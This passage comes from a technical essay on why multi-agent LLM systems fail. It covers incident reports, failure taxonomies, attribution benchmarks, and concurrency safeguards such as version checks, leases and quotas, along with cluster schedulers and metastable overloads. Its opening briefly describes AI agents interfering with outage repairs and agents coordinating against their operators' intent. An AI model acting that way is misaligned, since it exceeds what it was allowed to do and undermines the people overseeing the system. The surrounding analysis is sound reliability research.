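Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, also treats such an outage as a future event in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, and gives no example of one that has happened. He expects companies to let AI agents respond to faults without waiting for a person. He fears the agents will try to repair something they do not understand and make it worse. Engineers would then have to work out both the original fault and what the agents had done, possibly while the agents continued to interfere.

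In another incident, on the evening of 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis became stranded in San Francisco after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) mentions heavy traffic, which could have stranded the vehicles even if they had not affected one another.

Security research provides firmer evidence that AI agents can interact in ways their operators did not intend. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work separately coordinated through shared infrastructure.

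The shortage of documented outages is weak evidence that outages are rare. Companies rarely have to report them publicly, and an engineer who finds that every agent followed its instructions may record the cause as a configuration error.

### How far to trust an incident report

Incident reports are the best evidence of how real failures unfold. No experiment would have led anyone to guess that a forgotten software setting, a frozen alarm program and trees could combine as they did in Ohio. But the decisive fact in a report looks easier to spot than it was, because the reader already knows the outcome. Before October 2025, the Enactor's early version check was one of a great many checks in AWS's software, and nobody had a particular reason to worry about it.

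Investigators can reduce this problem by testing what would have happened otherwise. The Task Force simulated the Ohio grid with and without certain failures. When the simulation included a power plant that had actually shut down at 13:31, the loss of the first line no longer left the grid one failure away from a dangerous overload. The simulations also showed that the 14:02 failure of another line, in southern Ohio, had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. That failure mattered only because MISO's state estimator still treated the line as working. AWS published no such tests, so claims about which fact would have prevented each step of its outage are inferences from its description.

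Who writes the report also matters. Two governments set up the Task Force, which could question several companies and compare their records. FirstEnergy told the Task Force that operators had discovered the first line failure during MISO's call at 15:36, but it found no sign of this in the control room's logs or telephone transcripts. A report by FirstEnergy alone might have presented this claim as fact.

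Waymo's account changed as others asked questions. Its December blog post gave the number of dark signals its vehicles had crossed but not the number of times they had stopped. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the company's refusal to give regulators that figure in January. Waymo released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, the company still declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic. Critics' reports can also be wrong. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 had been in the area. It had apparently counted each stop as a separate vehicle.

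Even an accurate and independent report cannot show how often a failure occurs. AWS promises a public summary only when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before August 2003 without a blackout. Dividing Waymo's 1,593 stops by its 7,000 crossings does not give a reliable failure rate, because many of the stops may have had nothing to do with dark signals. AWS's Enactors may often have installed old plans when no clean-up was running. AWS could probably count these cases from its own logs, but its report does not include the number.

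## Execution logs and practitioner surveys

Since 2025, several groups have collected execution logs from teams of language-model agents, sorted the failures by type and counted how often each type occurs.

### How often coordination is at fault

The standard catalogue is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived from *traces*. A trace is the record of one run, including the agents' messages and actions. They built the catalogue in three stages:

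1. Six experts read 150 traces from five agent systems and named each kind of failure as they met it, without a list to start from. They stopped when further traces revealed nothing new.
2. Three annotators separately labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three such rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
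3. OpenAI's o1 model used the definitions to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps; not recognising that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning; drifting off the task |
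| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly; checking too little or not at all |

About a third of the failures therefore count as misalignment between agents, but the largest kind in this group, acting against one's own reasoning, can affect an agent working alone. It makes up 13.2% of all failures. The kinds that most clearly involve communication are making an assumption instead of asking, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, which together make up about 10% of all failures. Some failures in the other groups may also involve coordination, such as when one agent repeats another's step.

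Cemri and colleagues also tested some remedies, which gives better evidence of what caused a failure than labelling it does. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the last word raised the success rate by 9.4% without changing the model.

MAST barely covers failures caused by bad timing, and none of its 14 kinds of failure describes two agents changing the same thing at once. *Position* (2026), which argues that many failures arise when agents read and write shared data at the same time, still links MAST's misalignment group to outdated readings and inconsistent data. It puts the group at 36.9%, a figure that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives for MAST based on just over 200 traces. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*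 (2026) argues more convincingly that such failures are largely missing from catalogues like MAST because current benchmarks do not make agents compete for shared data.

### Newer models and successful runs

The traces behind MAST come from old models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates between agents running on open-weight models, some of them newer, such as GPT-OSS-120B. They labelled 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and compared them with 500 that ended in a right one.

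| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Even among the successful debates, 91% contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed debates, so it does not explain why some failed. Poor coordination was almost four times as common in the failed ones. Mistakes also went uncorrected in 95% of the failed debates, but this is almost true by definition, since a debate that corrects its mistakes usually ends with the right answer.

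Letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on questions that required facts from several documents. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

None of these models is among the strongest of 2026. The best evidence on the strongest models still comes from experiments such as those by Paliskara and colleagues, in which teams of current models did worse than a coordinator.

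### Bug reports and a survey of developers

Bug reports suggest a much smaller role for coordination. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 385 faults into 34 types, using a sample drawn from 13,602 bug reports and code fixes in 40 public projects that make software for agents. Only six of the faults (1.6%) involved coordinating operations that run at the same time. The most common root causes were data in a form the receiving program did not expect (28%) and changes in other software the project relied on (22%).

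This is compatible with MAST because the two studies counted different things. Shah and colleagues counted defects in code, and 234 of the 385 came from frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents. Only 37 came from finished applications. Agents can miscommunicate even when the toolkit used to build them works correctly. The sample may also underrepresent *race conditions*, faults in which the result depends on which operation finishes first. The researchers excluded reports of problems that nobody could reproduce, and race conditions are often hard to reproduce because they depend on exact timing.

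The researchers then surveyed 145 practitioners, who gave the fault types an average relevance of 3.97 out of 5. Most said the list matched their experience, but several said it omitted failures between agents, such as misread messages and tasks stuck waiting for each other. One wrote that in multi-agent systems "the biggest problems come from coordination between agents". Respondents rated how relevant each fault was, not how often it occurred, so the survey does not show whether this respondent's experience is typical.

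From these comments, Shah and colleagues conclude that race conditions and conflicts over shared data need to be separated from failures in how agents delegate work and interpret messages. The remedies differ. If two freight-yard agents book the same crane slot at once, a commit check can reject the second booking. But if agent A asks B to "move the steel to Friday", meaning the delivery, and B moves the crane booking instead, the booking passes the check because Friday's slot is free. A clearer message would have prevented this mistake.

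### Failures that return a success code

Developers can report only the failures they notice. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) catalogue five failures in gateways, programs that pass requests from applications to language models run by several providers. They distinguish loud failures, which trigger an error or an alarm, from silent ones, in which the software returns its normal success code. Two of the five are silent.

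One silent failure occurred in the researchers' own test system, which kept all conversation histories in one shared store. While one request waited for a model's reply, other requests could change the store, and the last to finish overwrote the others' changes. A score for how well conversations kept their context after a switch of provider fell from nearly perfect with five simultaneous conversations to about 28% with 100. Every request still returned the success code, and response times and error rates looked normal. The researchers found the fault only because they also measured whether the replies fitted the conversations.

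Pandey and Singh argue that silent failures are under-represented in bug reports because developers mostly investigate what their alarms catch. If so, the 1.6% from bug reports is probably too low. Five cases are too few to estimate by how much, especially as two come from the researchers' own tests. But *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes silent failures in live systems that went undiscovered for hours to months while every detector reported normal operation.

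A run that ends normally may still have produced a wrong answer. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of three agents on 165 questions. The team marked its answers to 98 of them as usable. A language model compared 30 of these answers with the reference answers and judged 12 correct.

### Finding the agent and the step

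*Failure attribution* means finding which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which no possible continuation succeeds. The responsible agent is the one that took that step.

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs, 58 of which have longer and more complex logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the benchmark's original results as 25.5% of steps correctly identified on one of its two sets and 8.8% on the other.

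Later benchmarks include TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, and *Who&When Pro*. The latter has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent methods on all of these benchmarks. The table gives the best result in each column, so the two figures in a row may come from different methods.

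| Benchmark | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, longer logs | 68% | 29% |
| Who&When, shorter logs | 68% | 48% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |
| Runs with an inserted error | 69% | 72% |

Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Qwen3.8-Max identified the correct step in 72% of the runs with an inserted error but in only 12% of the longer Who&When logs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists an accuracy of 41% on those longer logs for FAMAS, a method that does not use a language model. FAMAS's accuracy was only 24% on the shorter logs.

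These scores are hard to interpret because a failure may not have a single decisive step. A method can also score higher by learning where in a log the labelled steps usually fall, so *Structural Baselines Matter* measures how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

Automated judges do better on the broader question of whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, agreement between people and a judge that could run code and tests was 0.83, compared with 0.93 among the people themselves.

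### When the fault is in the order of events

Sometimes an incident occurs even though no agent takes a wrong step. In an invented example, a train has 12 free places for containers, and a shared register shows how many are left. Agent E needs eight places and agent F needs six.

| Time | Agent E's log | Agent F's log | Register shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads 12 free places | | 12 |
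| 10:00:20 | | Reads 12 free places | 12 |
| 10:01:10 | Books 8, writes 4 left | | 4 |
| 10:01:40 | | Books 6, writes 6 left | 6 |

Each agent's log looks correct on its own. It shows that the agent found enough free places, booked what it needed and subtracted that number correctly. But together the two agents booked 14 places on a train with 12, and the register still shows six free, so a third agent could make the overbooking worse.

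*CoAgent* (2026) describes a similar failure and explains that it is a fault of order because the agents could not have produced the same final state by working one after the other. If E had gone first, F would have found only four places left, and if F had gone first, E would have found six, so the train would not have been overbooked in either order.

F would be to blame at 10:01:40 under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assuming that nobody can cancel a booking. Until then, F could have reread the register. But changing only F would not solve the problem, because E might write last next time. The definition assumes that only one agent acts at each step, so it is better suited to agents that take turns than to agents that work in parallel.

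An investigator who doesn't know the order of events can easily reach a plausible but wrong explanation. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), an agent investigating database incidents could read about 406,000 lines of code, but only the running system recorded the order in which operations had occurred. The agent's wrong explanations were consistent with everything it could see.

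Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that adding more detail to a log does not always help. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built a tool that links the sending of each message to its receipt, so an investigator can follow a problem from one agent to another. When they delayed one message in ChatDev by a second, the run took 59 seconds longer on average. The median increase was under seven seconds, so a few slow runs account for much of that average. Tracing messages would not explain the overbooking, because E and F never exchanged any. An investigator would need to know which version of the register each agent had read before it wrote.

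### What the collections leave out

Most of these traces come from benchmark tasks, such as writing a small program or answering a question. Benchmarks rarely include rival owners or a crane that several firms need, so the failure rates may not apply to a working yard. The totals also depend on the mix of systems, because in MAST one system often stopped too early while another tended to repeat steps. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) therefore derives a separate list of failures for each system, although MAST's fixed list remained a strong baseline in its experiments.

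Language models also assigned most of the labels. When Cemri and colleagues tested o1 against human experts, it missed 23% of the failures the experts marked, and about one in six of its labels were wrong. Errors at this rate matter little for the three large groups but could badly distort the share of a rare kind of failure, such as withholding information, which makes up less than 1% of the total.

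These collections do not record missed opportunities as failures. Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure if it does not achieve its task, so the trips of the two half-full trucks would count as successes. Attribution benchmarks contain only failed runs, so they would leave these trips out.

An analyst would have to search the successful trips for pairs with the same destination, similar departure times and loads that fit in one truck to find the wasted €200. Even this might not be enough if the trucks had left an hour apart. The logs would show when each truck left but not whether its customer would have accepted a different time, because neither agent had reason to ask.

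## Building a shared state: ownership, fresh data and checks before acting

Logs can show how two agents overbooked a train, but only afterwards. To prevent the overbooking, the runtime needs an accurate record of the places left and the ability to reject the second booking. Several mechanisms help provide these, and a small example is enough to compare them.

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier are writing a program together. They share a limit of 20 calls to a tool that runs commands, and each agent counts its own calls.

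### An owner for the shared limit

The executor plans twelve calls and the verifier plans ten. Each plan fits the budget, but the combined 22 calls exceed it. Heng proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget by checking only their own spending, because two requests can each be valid at the start and still exceed the budget together. Somebody has to own the limit by keeping the total and being able to refuse a call. A team lead can do this only if every call needs the lead's approval.

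Heng tested this on TeamBench, a benchmark that gives the three roles different permissions. Teams using gpt-6-sol did one task with a budget of 20 calls, five times under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Runs over budget | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57–72 per run |
| Team that sees the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Runtime refuses call 21 | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |

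Seeing the count helped, since the median for ordinary teams was 70. But agents that clashed after reading the same count would usually push their team only a few calls over, so much of the remaining excess probably came from agents that kept making calls anyway.

The zero in the last row is by design, because the tool could not run a 21st call. The task scores are more informative. Refusing calls did not lower the average, which was 0.874 out of 1, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams. Still, five runs of one task with one model is a very small sample. Four runs out of five going over the limit is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

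An owner must also track the right quantity. In an earlier round of 27 runs, Heng's safeguard made no difference because it didn't track the quantity the benchmark scored, and teams issued 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

### Version numbers

The owner's count can be correct while an agent's reading of it is out of date. To reveal this, the runtime gives each record a *version number* and increases it whenever the record changes.

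For example, the executor reads "15 calls left, version 7" and takes three minutes to decide what to do. Meanwhile, the verifier uses six calls, and the record becomes "9 calls left, version 8". The executor then submits a request for ten calls with version 7. Because the versions differ, the runtime rejects the request and sends the executor the updated record.

A version number can also reveal a change that leaves the value the same. In a small test of eight cases, Heng reissued a source document without altering its figures, which left three results citing a superseded version. Checks based only on current values accepted the outdated results in all eight cases. Two methods that reread the source versions before accepting any result never accepted an outdated one.

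### Commit checks

A commit check has to compare the versions and make the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise the record can change between the comparison and the action, as happened to the delayed Enactor in the AWS outage.

Database researchers worked out this method, called *optimistic concurrency control*, by 1981. Heng gives three conditions for it to work with agents:

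1. Each request lists every record that the agent relied on, with its version.
2. Every change to a record raises its version.
3. The runtime checks the versions and makes the change in one uninterruptible step.

The result is then the same as if the agents had taken turns, in the order the runtime accepted their requests. The runtime accepts a request only if every record the agent used is unchanged since the agent read it. The agent could therefore have read those records just before the runtime accepted its request, and still have made the same one.

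With language-model agents, it is hard to list every record that a request relies on. A price that an agent read five turns ago may have shaped the order it places now, even if the order does not mention the price. The runtime could assume that each request relies on everything in the agent's context. That would be safe, but the runtime would also reject requests because of changes that did not matter.

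Agents that decide slowly lose a lot of time to rejected requests. Suppose the other agents change the count at random moments, once a minute on average, and the executor takes T minutes to decide. The chance that the count is unchanged when it finishes is e^(−T). If T is three, this is about 5%, so the executor would need around 20 attempts, or an hour of reasoning, to make one successful request.

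A narrower check avoids most of these rejections. If the executor needs four calls, the runtime can test whether at least four remain instead of whether the count has changed. This works if the executor's plan does not depend on the exact count.

### Changes that come undone

A commit check protects an action only at the moment it takes effect. Heng studied what can go wrong before and after that moment in τ²-bench Telecom, a benchmark in which a simulated customer controls a phone and an AI assistant controls the carrier's settings. Heng planted failures in 12 tasks and compared three versions of the runtime. One had no added checks. Another tested each action against three company rules when the assistant took it. The full runtime added version checks and a monitor that sent a notice if a completed change was no longer in effect.

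| Planted failure | No added checks | Rule checks | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that a current rule could catch | 14 of 34 episodes | 0 of 35 | 0 of 34 |
| Fact that changed after the assistant read it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Completed change that was silently undone | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The table gives the number of episodes in which the failure caused damage. Ordinary rule checks were enough for the failures in the top row, so the additional mechanisms did not help there.

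After a change was undone, the average score was 0.07 with rule checks and 1.00 with the full version. The assistants did not notice the reversals themselves and treated the job as done unless they received a notice. When they received one, they redid the change in all 15 episodes. Those episodes came from only three tasks, and Heng caused every reversal deliberately, so the result shows that a notice can work but not how often one would be needed.

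The benchmark's own grader did not penalise assistants for acting on old readings, so it missed the problem in the middle row and gave full marks to assistants that had done so under the rule checks.

Heng expects a simpler monitor to do as well if it is responsible for the completed change. Many computer clusters already use such a monitor. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* covers three systems that Google built to run programs across many machines. It describes a loop that repeatedly compares the desired state with the observed one and corrects any difference. For example, if someone asked for five copies of a program and only four are running, the loop starts another.

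### Tracking the right facts as rules change

Version checks cover only the facts that the runtime records, so they miss any unrecorded fact that a new rule makes important. Heng examined this in the simulated purchasing projects where sharing only the necessary fields cost 28% as much as sharing every field. At first, a purchase needed ordinary approval and enough money. Later rules added special approval for hazardous goods, then clearance for certain suppliers.

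Across 40,000 checks of possible actions, a runtime that kept the original fields and rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. When it applied the new rules to the original fields, it accepted no invalid actions but blocked 2,618 valid ones that it could have approved with more fields. When it chose new fields without refreshing their values, it accepted 5,244 invalid actions and unnecessarily refused 5,580 others.

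The 28% method chose its fields again after each rule change and made neither kind of error. In 50 of the 200 projects, a final rule depended on a purchasing freeze that no available field recorded, and the program correctly reported that it could not find a sufficient set of fields. No AI agents took part. The method was bound to make no errors in projects this small, so the useful finding is the saving, which may differ in a real system with many more fields.

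### Reservations and leases

An agent that needs several calls may do better to start only when all of them are guaranteed. A *reservation* sets resources aside before the agent uses them. If the executor reserves 8 of the 20 calls, the runtime shows the other agents only 12.

If the executor crashes after making three of its eight reserved calls, the other five are wasted. A *lease* is a reservation with a time limit, and any unused calls return to the common budget when it expires. The limit is hard to choose when agents' thinking time varies, because a short lease may expire while the executor is still working, and a long one keeps calls from agents that could use them. The runtime must also check the lease at every call, because a delayed agent may keep acting after its lease has expired.

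Reservations can cause deadlock too. If the executor and the verifier each need twelve calls but have reserved only ten, both will wait for two more. The deadlock ends when a lease expires, but the agents may then repeat it. As with the crane and the dock, making each agent reserve everything it needs in one step prevents this.

### Quotas split in advance

The team can avoid most of this by dividing the budget before starting, for example into two calls for the planner, twelve for the executor and six for the verifier. The runtime then checks each agent only against its own quota, so the total cannot exceed 20 calls even if the agents never communicate.

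However, the executor may run out of calls while the verifier still has some left. Quotas also work only for limits that people can divide. The freight yard can split the crane's hours between firms, but that does not stop two firms from choosing the same hour.

Heng tried quotas of 14 calls for the executor and six for the verifier. None of the five teams exceeded the call limit, and four passed the task completely, compared with two of five when the runtime enforced a single limit for the whole team. This comparison favours the quotas, because the single-limit runs also had to satisfy a separate check that Heng turned off for the quota runs. Another safeguard, which stopped the team when fewer than five calls would remain, kept teams within the limit but left some calls unused.

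### Admission limits and randomised retry

Even agents that stay within their budget can overload a tool by using it at the same time. An *admission limit* caps how many requests the tool accepts at once. If the limit is one and all three agents call together, the tool rejects two requests. If both rejected agents retry after exactly one second, they clash again.

Random waiting times separate them. Suppose each of three agents picks one of k moments at random. The chance that all three pick different moments is

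(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k).

If three agents each pick a random moment to retry, the chance that they all pick different moments is 22% with three moments to choose from, 72% with ten and about 86% with twenty. Agents do not know how many others are waiting, so a common rule is to double the range of waiting times after each refusal.

The runtime should choose the random times itself, because the language models in the minority game made little use of the random numbers they received. A refusal should also include the reason, because waiting helps when the tool is busy but not when the agents have already used all 20 calls.

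### Three ways to schedule a cluster

The same problems occur in cluster schedulers, which assign programs to thousands of machines. These schedulers provide much more evidence on the overhead of shared state, but they are conventional software with fixed rules, so they cannot show how well language-model agents respond to a refusal.

In *Omega*, Schwarzkopf, Konwinski and colleagues (2013) compared three designs:

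| Design | What a scheduler sees | How it avoids conflicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central scheduler | The whole cluster | Places one job at a time | A slow decision delays every job behind it |
| Mesos | Only the machines it is offered | Offers each free resource to one scheduler at a time | A slow decision ties up the resources on offer |
| Omega | The whole cell, a group of machines managed together | Checks for conflicts at commit | Schedulers repeat work after a conflict |

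With a central scheduler, quick jobs can get stuck behind difficult ones. Google's scheduler sometimes took tens of seconds to place a long-running service. But Google's engineers looked for another design mainly because they had found it surprisingly difficult to maintain a single program that followed many different policies.

Hindman, Konwinski and colleagues argue in *Mesos* that a central scheduler would need a full description of what every program requires, including programs that nobody has written yet. Mesos instead offers resources to each scheduler, which can accept or reject them. In the budget example, the runtime would offer the unused calls to the executor, wait for its answer and then offer the rest to the verifier. Mesos withdraws an offer if the scheduler takes too long to answer, so an offer works much like a lease. It also counts offered resources towards the scheduler's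 share, which encourages schedulers to answer quickly.

Mesos suits short tasks because they free up resources often. The median task took 23 seconds in a Facebook cluster that Hindman and colleagues describe. Mesos placed tasks near their data almost as well as possible, and it ran with 50,000 emulated machines.

Each scheduler in Omega has its own frequently updated copy of the cell's state and can claim any resource that its permissions and priority allow. No central program allocates resources. When a scheduler commits a plan, Omega normally accepts every part that does not conflict with changes made in the meantime. The scheduler then updates its copy and retries the rest.

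Schwarzkopf and colleagues simulated all three designs with workloads based on Google's clusters, using one scheduler for quick batch jobs and another for long-running services. In the Mesos simulation, the service scheduler held nearly all the free resources while it made slow decisions. The batch scheduler repeatedly tried to place jobs on the few resources left, and the simulation abandoned some jobs after 1,000 attempts. Omega placed every job, with waiting times similar to those of a central scheduler with a fast route for batch jobs.

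The comparison came from Google, which was developing Omega. It modelled an early version of Mesos that offered all available resources to one scheduler at once, which Mesos's developers agreed was a limitation. Smaller offers would tie up fewer resources but might make large jobs harder to place.

### How often Omega's schedulers clashed

The researchers then replayed real workloads using much of Google's production code. In one of the company's largest and busiest clusters, service jobs averaged more than one conflict each once the scheduler took about ten seconds per job. The conflicts made the service scheduler about 40% busier, and jobs began to wait longer than the 30-second target. When the scheduler made decisions faster, conflicts were rare enough to be acceptable.

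In another cluster, dividing batch jobs among three schedulers let each decision take about 15 seconds instead of four before the system fell behind. Jobs averaged only about 0.1 conflicts each. The researchers did not expect the approach to handle hundreds of schedulers easily, because each needs an up-to-date copy of the cell's state.

Omega also had two to three times as many conflicts when it treated any change to a machine as invalidating a plan, even if the machine still had room. This is the same mistake as refusing the executor four calls because the count fell from 15 to nine. Requiring every task in a job to start together roughly doubled conflicts, because one failure meant placing them all again.

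These rates would probably be higher for three agents that share one budget. Omega's schedulers could usually choose among many machines, so they often picked different ones, but with a shared budget every call changes the same count. Language-model agents may also take minutes instead of seconds to decide. Narrow checks, leases or quotas would help them more than repeated attempts.

Information about the whole cell also let an experimental Google scheduler find idle machines and estimate how much extra workers would speed up large data-processing jobs. Users normally had to choose the number of workers themselves, and often picked numbers such as 5, 11, 200 or 1,000 by experience or guesswork. In simulations, 50–70% of these jobs could benefit from extra workers, although the estimates assumed that doubling the workers would halve the time. A Mesos scheduler has information only about the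 resources it is offered, so it cannot plan this way for the whole cluster.

### What large schedulers do now

Google later added many of Omega's ideas, including multiple schedulers, to Omega's predecessor, Borg. Kubernetes, Google's open-source successor to these systems, keeps a shared store in which every object has a version number that is checked when a change is committed. Programs must reach the store through an interface that also enforces rules, whereas Omega gave trusted components direct access.

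Other large systems let schedulers work in parallel. ByteDance's post for CNCF (2024), a cloud-computing foundation, describes Gödel, a scheduler that usually runs as several parts, which plan at the same time and rely on optimistic concurrency. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) describes a shared-state system that combines this approach with a limit on the total number of regular tasks. Apache Mesos' *Mesos Architecture* now carries a notice that the project has retired. Projects end for many reasons, so this is weak evidence against resource offers.

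Parallel schedulers that share state can still miss a better joint plan. According to *A Kubernetes Scheduler Plugin for Cluster-Wide Placement Optimisation* (2026), the default Kubernetes scheduler runs several workers that place jobs independently. It can remove tasks from one machine to make room, but it cannot coordinate removals across several machines. The paper's plugin adds a separate program that plans for the whole cluster while the default scheduler continues to work. For the two half-full trucks, an equivalent program would search the shared bookings for trips to combine.

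Software for language-model agents is less mature. Sifakis points out that protocols such as MCP and A2A, which connect agents to tools and to one another, let agents communicate but do not ensure that they interact reliably. *Beyond Storage* (2026), a survey of state in distributed systems, finds that most systems still report only coarse measurements and do not directly show conflicts over shared state. An operator may therefore see that a system is slow but not which agents are competing for which record.

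### The price of a central record

Each check with an owner takes time. If a check took a twentieth of a second, 20 of them would add one second, which hardly matters to agents that take minutes to plan. The same delay would be serious for a scheduler that placed thousands of tasks a second and had to wait for each check.

All work can also stop if a central record fails. Mesos keeps standby copies of its central program, and a replacement can rebuild the list of running tasks from information held by the machines and schedulers. The owner of the call budget could recover in a similar way if the tool kept its own log. Omega stores its state using Paxos, a method by which several machines agree on one sequence of changes even if some fail. This reduces the risk of a stoppage, but the machines must exchange messages before they accept a change.

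Copying data to more machines does not solve the problem of a *network split*, in which machines keep running but some cannot reach the others. Suppose there are two copies of the call budget, and a split leaves the executor with one and the verifier with the other. The executor uses 15 calls, but the verifier's copy still shows 20 remaining, as it would if the executor had used none. If the verifier then requests ten calls, the machine holding its copy can approve the request and risk breaking the budget, or refuse and perhaps stop useful work unnecessarily. The *CAP theorem*, a standard result about distributed data, proves that no system can guarantee both consistent data and an answer to every request during a split.

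Whether the runtime should approve or refuse a request during the split depends on the harm a wrong approval could cause. A few extra calls may cost only a little money, so the runtime could approve them and settle the account later. Two loads on one crane could injure someone, so the runtime should refuse. For budgets, quotas can avoid the problem because each side can keep using its own share during the split, though it can't use what the other side leaves unspent.

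### When to stay decentralised

The designers of Kubernetes combined many small control loops instead of directing everything from one place. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* argues that central direction may be easier to build at first but tends to become brittle when unexpected errors or changes occur. This claim rests on engineers' experience rather than a measured comparison. The control loops still depend on a central record, which is kept in a shared store.

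Decentralised decisions make some goals harder to guarantee. Omega's designers left fairness between schedulers to emerge from their separate choices, helped by limits on each scheduler and monitoring afterwards. This was acceptable at Google because business needs mattered more than fairness. Schwarzkopf and colleagues acknowledge that central control makes it easier to guarantee fairness, or to guarantee that no job waits for ever. Hindman and colleagues accept that separate schedulers may pack machines less efficiently than a central one and do badly when programs restrict where other programs can run.

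Some agents do not need a shared record. Two agents can safely work in parallel if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. Heng adds that "reads" must include everything that could make an action invalid, such as a shared budget. If the verifier needs only the executor's finished program, it can wait for that program or test a numbered version instead of following every edit.

A shared record also needs an operator everyone accepts. Rival carriers may not want a competitor to see their bookings or control the software that can reject those bookings. They could still divide the crane's working day into fixed periods for each firm and keep their customers' details private.

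## Seeing an incident coming from system-wide data

A commit check stops a bad booking only after an agent has built its plan around it. It also cannot prevent a failure caused by too many valid requests. People with data from the whole system may be able to act earlier, because they can notice that the system has become easy to disrupt or that several plans are about to clash.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

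Suppose the freight yard's booking software can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. An agent that gets no answer within three seconds repeats the request, up to twice. If the software slows down for half a minute, the repeated requests lengthen the queue and cause more requests to time out. When the software returns to full speed, it receives up to 180 requests a second, so most agents still get no answer in time and keep repeating their requests.

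This is a metastable failure. Nothing is broken any more, but late answers cause repeats, which make more answers late. Engineers had names for particular cases, such as "retry storm" and "death spiral", before *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) put them into one framework. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

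Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They found 22 at 11 organisations, including one from Twitter that they added separately, although some reports were too vague for them to be sure. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable. Repeated requests sustained about half of the failures, and the longest lasted more than three days.

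A system is *vulnerable* if it copes with its normal load but a temporary overload could leave it stuck. It is *stable* if it would always recover once the trigger had gone. Huang and colleagues prove that a system is stable whenever its normal load is below

C_stable = C_norm / (w_L × w_C).

Here C_norm is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the yard, two repeats can triple the load and nothing reduces the capacity, so the limit is 100/3, or about 33 requests a second. At 60 requests a second the software is vulnerable, even though 40% of its capacity is idle and every answer arrives on time. Allowing only one repeat would raise the limit to 50, while allowing unlimited repeats would leave no safe load.

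The yard could buy enough capacity to stay below the limit, but most operators choose not to. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Limiting traffic to what the database can handle alone would be safe but would waste most of the cache's benefit. Charapko (2024) adds in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that some systems cannot avoid the vulnerable state.

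### Measures that reveal the danger

During an overload, engineers have to act before feedback grows too strong. Huang and colleagues prove that the system will recover if, by the time the trigger ends, feedback has worsened the balance of load and capacity by a factor of less than C_norm divided by the normal load. For the booking software, this is 100/60, or about 1.67. A useful warning sign is therefore total requests, including repeats, divided by original requests. Each agent has a record of only its own repeats, so somebody has to add them up across all agents.

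In an experiment with a replicated database, Huang and colleagues temporarily cut the processing power of its main server. Clients repeated a request up to four times if they got no answer within three seconds.

| Cut in processing power | Duration | Client load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | Normal | Did not recover |
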